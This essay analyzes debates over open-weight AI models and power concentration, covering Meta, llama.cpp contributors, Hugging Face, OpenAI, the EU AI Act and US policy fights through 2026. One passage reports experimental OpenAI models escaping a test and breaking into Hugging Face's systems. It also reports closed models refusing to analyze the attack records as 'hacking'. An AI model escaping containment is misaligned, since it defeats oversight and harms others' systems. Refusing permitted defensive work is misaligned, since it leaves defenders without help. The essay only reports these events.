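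The memo is weaker support than it looks, because it gives one engineer's opinion and doesn't measure what Meta saved. Its title was "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. If its author was right, open models helped Meta but threatened Google and OpenAI.

Meta has also become more cautious, with Zuckerberg writing in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. That fits the view that Meta releases models when it suits the business. It fits less well with the idea that open releases reliably make Meta more powerful, because then Meta would have had good reason to continue. Perhaps the free labor was worth less than the memo suggested, or Meta thought its competitors were getting too much of it.

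### Who makes open models run at home?

Competitors got some of the benefit from open models. Georgi Gerganov started the free program llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run LLaMA without an expensive graphics chip. Three years later, it supported 104 families of models. Chinese companies had designed 36 of the model architectures it could run, twice as many as the large American technology companies had.

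Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, asked who did this work and who gained influence from it. Widder also co-wrote the 2023 critique, so the study extends that argument and isn't an independent test of it. The researchers collected 7,681 code contributions that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, and sorted them by the files they changed. They identified contributors' employers mainly from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and read company statements, blogs and project discussions to learn why companies took part.

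Individual contributors' share fell from about 65 percent in the first quarters to about 30 percent by 2026, as company employees and the core team did more. Volunteers may still have done as much as before, since companies may have added work that nobody else would have done.

Nvidia's share of the work on llama.cpp's Vulkan code rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. Vulkan is an open standard for programming graphics chips from different makers, which makes it an alternative to Nvidia's own CUDA. One of Nvidia's contributions added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have, and another developer promptly asked whether a version for all chips could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as steering a shared standard toward Nvidia's hardware. The addition did give Nvidia an advantage, but it doesn't stop AMD's chips from working.

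Open code also helped Nvidia's competitors. AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, took llama.cpp's CUDA code and added thin translation layers so it would run on their chips. This took far less work than writing their own code.

Lee and colleagues found that companies that release models contribute little of the code that runs them. In the 69 model families they studied, each with at least five accepted contributions, the median model owner had contributed nothing to the code for its own model, and all the owners together had made 6.7 percent of the contributions. Core maintainers made 34.4 percent, and people whose employer was unknown made 30.2 percent. The complaint about free labor is convincing here, because companies publish weights and collect the credit while other people make the models usable on ordinary computers.

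Contribution counts are a crude measure of power. A one-line correction counts as much as a major new feature, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't measure adoption, revenue or strategic importance. The counts also omit contributions that maintainers rejected, even though the ability to reject contributions is a large part of controlling a project.

### Hugging Face in the middle

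In February 2026, Gerganov and his core team became full-time employees of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. llama.cpp kept its permissive MIT license. Hugging Face's staff had already helped write the script that converts models from the company's format into llama.cpp's, and the feature that downloads models from Hugging Face's site. Lee and colleagues think Hugging Face is close to being an "obligatory passage point", a place that everyone who wants to run an open model has to go through.

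Hugging Face is an odd example of concentration because it is tiny compared with Google or Amazon. Its annual revenue was reportedly about $70 million in 2023. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD have all invested in it, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. Its business depends on competing companies being willing to use it.

Users have some protection if Hugging Face abuses its position, because they can copy the code and develop it themselves. Hugging Face once moved another of its programs, text-generation-inference, to a restrictive license without consulting the developers who relied on it. One of them told Osborne and colleagues that a handful of companies, including his own, then copied the code and continued to develop it together. People could do the same with llama.cpp, but they would have to find and pay new maintainers,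 since the current ones work for Hugging Face. Two investors had funded Gerganov's company, and nobody had set up a lasting way to pay for the work.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness

Widder and colleagues use OpenAI to show how a company can benefit from calling itself "open" and later stop working openly. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish their research and code, and promised to share its patents. But as early as 2016, Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told *Wired* that there would be a lot OpenAI was not ready to release.

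In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people could misuse it to produce deceptive or abusive text. By June a student, Connor Leahy, had replicated it but decided not to publish his version. Researchers at Brown University published their own replication in August, arguing that many others could do the same. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse.

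That same year, OpenAI set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It later gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing competition as well as safety. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, said the company's earlier openness had been wrong.

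Widder and colleagues regard the warnings of danger partly as marketing, since OpenAI sold access to models that it called too dangerous to release. This is a little unfair, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block a customer who misuses it, and can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. But the admission about competitors supports their view that safety wasn't the only reason.

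Widder, West and Whittaker wrongly write that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft effectively folded it into Microsoft "as a division of the corporation". Their abstract more accurately calls OpenAI "a for-profit partnered with Microsoft". OpenAI had also kept its nonprofit, whose board still controlled the new company. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had no seat on it. Altman returned within days with Microsoft's support, so Microsoft clearly had influence. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held a large minority stake in OpenAI of about 27 percent.

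OpenAI also resumed offering open-weight models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a standard open source license. It did not publish their training data, and it kept its strongest models closed.

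## How have advocates, critics and lawmakers answered?

Companies can also gain from openness if lawmakers exempt open models from rules that apply to closed ones. Before the European Parliament voted on its draft of the AI Act in 2023, Google warned the EU that the Act would have "a chilling effect on open collaboration". The chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, argued that the Act shouldn't cover open source AI. Widder and colleagues examined four arguments from this debate and accepted part of each.

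### Does openness make AI safer or more dangerous?

LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training datasets, argued in an open letter that openness makes AI safer because researchers and authorities can audit open models for risks. Widder and colleagues generally agreed, but they found it odd that LAION objected to rules requiring risk assessments and documentation, since auditors need much the same material. They also noted that LAION received support from Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose businesses depend on open models.

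Even when people can inspect a system, they might not do so. The 2023 paper's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the open source encryption software OpenSSL that could expose passwords and other private information. OpenSSL secured two-thirds of the world's websites but ran on about $2,000 a year in donations. Nobody reported the bug for about two years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others then gave $300,000 each to maintain the code.

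Heartbleed is good evidence against relying on volunteers, but it doesn't show that closed code is safer. One of the people who found it was a Google engineer, who could review the code because it was open. In *Open Source*, an interview the AI Now Institute published, Whittaker (2026) said that outside security researchers regularly examine the Signal app's code and report problems. She thinks nobody should trust Signal without that scrutiny.

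OpenAI's leaders argued the opposite, that openness is dangerous. Ilya Sutskever said people would eventually be able to do great harm with powerful models, so it made sense not to disclose them. In May 2023 OpenAI opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for existing models but wanted them for much more capable ones. Widder and colleagues thought this would protect OpenAI's products from stronger rivals. They also noted that Microsoft could gain either way, because its subsidiary GitHub was lobbying for open source while its partner OpenAI was lobbying for limits on the strongest models. These interests explain why the companies made their arguments, but the arguments could still be right.

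Widder and colleagues accepted that open models create security risks, since people can fine-tune them cheaply. But they asked why a similar model is any less dangerous when a customer rents it from Microsoft or Google. One difference, clearer now than it was in 2023, is that a company that hosts a model can keep its safeguards in place. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China warned about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported that the model could write complete programs for exploiting security flaws. The committees said anyone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

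But those safeguards can also hinder people defending against an attack. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hrant Kostanyan, writing in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), reports that leading closed models refused to analyze the records of the attack because their safeguards flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, one of Zhipu's open-weight models. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has an interest in telling this story, but the problem he describes is a real drawback of leaving safeguards to a few companies.

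### Do open models help small businesses compete?

In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to Congress that the government license generative AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that licensing would leave people relying on a few similar models with the same flaws, and that open models would add variety. Widder and colleagues answered that the industry was already this uniform, and that relying on a handful of open models would create the same weakness.

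LAION argued that small businesses could fine-tune open models instead of buying access to closed ones. In reply, Widder and colleagues called the resulting products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". These businesses usually still have to run the models on a large company's machines, and they inherit the original developer's training decisions.

Two months before the paper came out, Slater and Masiello (2023) made a more careful case than LAION's in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*. Derek Slater had helped build Google's public policy team, and he and Betsy Masiello run a policy consultancy. They conceded that everyone who builds on LLaMA is stuck with Meta's training choices, and cited Firefox and Android as open source products in markets that remained concentrated. But they thought much depended on whether smaller developers could make models good enough for most uses,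 even if large companies still had the best ones. Customers might then choose on price or service.

The evidence since 2023 favors this view over the barnacle comparison, because prices have fallen steeply and many customers have switched to open-weight models. The evidence for this view is weaker for services that still run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

Zeerak Talat, a computer scientist, argued that an exemption could hurt small businesses. If the law exempts the large company that releases a model but not the small one that fine-tunes it and sells the result, the small one has to pay for compliance.

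### Is open AI the key to innovation?

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo wrote that people could now customize a model in a few hours on a mid-priced laptop, while training a new one cost millions of dollars. Widder and colleagues called such statements true but said they rested on a narrow idea of innovation. Fine-tuning doesn't change who profits from AI or who risks harm from it, and it can amount to free product development for the company that made the model.

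That reply does not address the innovation argument, because a useful medical tool built on LLaMA is an innovation even if Meta also gains from it. Widder and colleagues also cite Slater and Masiello as advocates of the innovation argument, but Slater and Masiello's article is mostly about competition and reaches a conclusion close to the one in "Open (For Business)".

The paper is more convincing against Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, who wanted to exempt "open source and open access" AI from antitrust scrutiny. "Open access" would cover any model that customers can reach through an API, and that includes almost every language model on the market.

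### What did the EU exempt?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally exempts AI systems released under free and open source licenses. The exemption doesn't cover uses that are high-risk or prohibited, or that trigger transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption then removes two duties:

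| Developer's duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only if it has systemic risk | No | Yes |

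The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest companies therefore can't use the exemption for their most powerful models, which limits what they gained from lobbying.

But the exemption removes the documentation that Widder and colleagues thought auditors needed. It also partly confirms Talat's worry, because a small business that builds a high-risk product on an open model has to meet the Act's requirements for that product, while the model's developer owes the business nothing beyond what is already public. The Act does require open developers to summarize their training data, which is more than many of them had volunteered but much less than a dataset that others can use.

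David Atkinson, who was a lawyer at Ai2, the maker of Olmo, until January 2025, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open models should get hardly any special treatment. He says openness doesn't excuse copyright infringement or breaches of privacy, and he would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. He also finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones, or that they disrupt the dominance of a few companies. His approach would burden nonprofits such as Ai2 as well as Meta.

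### Who disagreed with the critique?

*WIRED* covered the paper in August 2023, and Singularity Hub covered the *Nature* version in November 2024. Most of the people who replied at length accepted the paper's critique and argued about what to do next. In Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller agreed that openness alone wouldn't democratize AI, but insisted that any alternative to the large companies' AI be open. They quoted Luis Villa, whom Widder, West and Whittaker thank in their paper for his feedback, and who wrote in a review that "'open' is not a magic bullet to the heart of power".

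Warso and Keller proposed two remedies:

- **Public compute.** The EU would pay for computing infrastructure on which independent developers could train open models. LAION had already petitioned for a publicly funded research facility of this kind.
- **A data commons.** People would share training data under rules that protect those who created it, and companies that use the data would have to give something back.

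Open Future then invited the paper's authors to a discussion. According to Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), the participants agreed that openness was no longer a universal remedy, and mentioned cryptocurrency as a technology that was open but still concentrated power.

The two remedies fit the paper's argument because they supply resources that a release of weights leaves out. But a data commons with rules about who may use it is less open than a dataset that anyone can download. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, suggests what the rules might look like, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The communities that sustained this sharing had clear membership, monitored use of the resource and punished abuse in proportion to its seriousness. His examples for AI include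 data cooperatives, which are owned by their members, much like credit unions. He expects free-riding to be a problem.

West's own AI Now Institute published *The Openness Imperative* in 2024, a month before the *Nature* article, but the chapter is more hopeful. It calls meaningful openness important because "it challenges entrenched and concentrated power dynamics". Both positions can be true, because the *Nature* abstract denied only that openness alone does this, and the AI Now chapter treats openness as one part of a larger program of publicly supported AI.

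Outright disagreement with "Open (For Business)" is rare. Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the Open Source Initiative, comes closest in *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence*. She argues that the paper underrates transparency and blames openness for a political problem: wealthy companies don't share what they earn from other people's work. Her criticism is fair as a complaint about emphasis, but "Open (For Business)" had called maximal openness a necessary condition of fair competition.

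Chatham House, a British policy institute, has published the more direct opposing view, though it does not respond to the paper. It treats concentrated power as a fundamental risk of AI and wider access as the way to reduce it. It mentions the BLOOM model as an example, though BLOOM depended on a state supercomputer.

Legal scholars have mostly built on the critique. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argued in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open-weight models would not by themselves democratize AI. Their *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) cites both versions of the critique and divides AI into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational records and controls, applications, and labor. They want lawmakers to ask how opening a particular component would affect safety, innovation, democratic control and national security.

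They deny that openness is good in itself for any component. Judging each component separately is useful to lawmakers, who could, for instance, demand a company's operating records without making it release its weights. However, their paper offers a research agenda and does not recommend particular rules.

Other scholars use the critique more narrowly. Garrido-Merchán cites the *Nature* version for its account of openwashing, but relies on a different work for the shortage of compute.

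Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* describes a possible bottleneck that the 2023 paper didn't discuss. It argues that power is moving from models to the software around them, which controls what an application can access, remember and do, and that the big labs are restricting access to this software. If so, open weights could become cheap and plentiful without weakening those companies much.

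### The American dispute over open weights

The US government at first decided to wait. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence of their risks and be ready to act. Nobel and colleagues call the NTIA's report the most thorough policy document on the subject, but complain that it dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. The same year, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047. The bill included safety duties that developers of the most powerful open-weight models couldn't have met, because nobody can update or recall copies that other people have downloaded.

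The dispute grew much sharper in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Reports suggested that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter opposing broad restrictions. According to the news report *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), the signatories included Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They wrote that open systems help "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available".

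James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a leading-edge closed model. But Microsoft, one of the 25, was already selling OpenAI's models through its cloud in 2023. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later.

This looks like the lobbying of 2023, when large companies praised openness for the access it gives to others. But small companies also had a lot to lose, and what helped Nvidia in this case helped them too. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models.

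In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi explains why Nvidia might want power over models to spread. If many organizations train and run their own models, none of them may grow strong enough to design its own chips. Openness could then disperse power among model developers while strengthening Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them. This would support the entrenchment claim in the chip market but count against it in the model market.

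Anthropic didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He was more worried that authoritarian governments would build models stronger than America's, whether or not they released them. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release.

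In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Mike Masnick (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Mandatory testing isn't a ban, but it could be harder on open developers than on closed ones, because open developers can't withdraw a released model if someone finds a new danger.

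The American government's rules remain unclear. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reported in August that the American safety review left out open-weight models. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished framework that amounted to licensing, though Conner could not tell which models it covered.

Congress has concentrated on government use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that there was still no general ban in mid-October. One House bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate proposal for the Defense Department would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Neither was law. Both proposals reflect an idea similar to the barnacle comparison, that a product built on someone else's model remains tied to that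 model's developer.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China accused Beijing of using cheap open models to create lasting dependence, as they believe it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The accusation is close to the entrenchment claim, applied to a state. The committees quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and noted that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

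The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it sounds. The committees say replacing a model can take months, while replacing telecoms equipment takes years, and a company keeps the weights it has downloaded even if Beijing blocks future versions. The committees want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models.

### Do open weights make a country independent?

Governments outside the United States and China have similar worries about both countries. Kostanyan compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. He cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' use of language models through APIs, a share that lets them set prices and terms for everyone else. He recommends that countries develop their own open-weight models, since most of the leading ones are Chinese.

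Whittaker thinks this promise of independence is false. In her February 2026 interview she called the term "open-source AI" "vibes-based", meaning that people use it for reassurance rather than technical precision. She sympathizes with countries that fear dependence on the United States and China. But she argues, as in the 2023 paper, that open models don't supply what is needed to build the next model, and adds that they don't give anyone the large companies' reach.

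Whittaker still sees practical uses for open models. They let an organization keep confidential data on its premises, and Signal uses a small one to find and blur faces in photos without sending the photos anywhere. She was too pessimistic in saying that large language models can't run on people's own devices, since Slater and Masiello had reported in 2023 that versions of LLaMA ran on phones. Signal, however, would need a model that worked well on all its users' phones.

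Both writers have a stake in the debate. Whittaker runs a messaging service that competes with Meta's WhatsApp. Kostanyan's employer, Reflection, signed the July letter and would gain if countries paid for open-weight models, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection. The company's first open-weight model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, so it needs about 250 GB of memory even if each parameter is stored in only 4 bits. A government could download Beam and nobody could take it back, but it would still have to buy or rent data-center chips, quite possibly from Nvidia, to run the model for the public.
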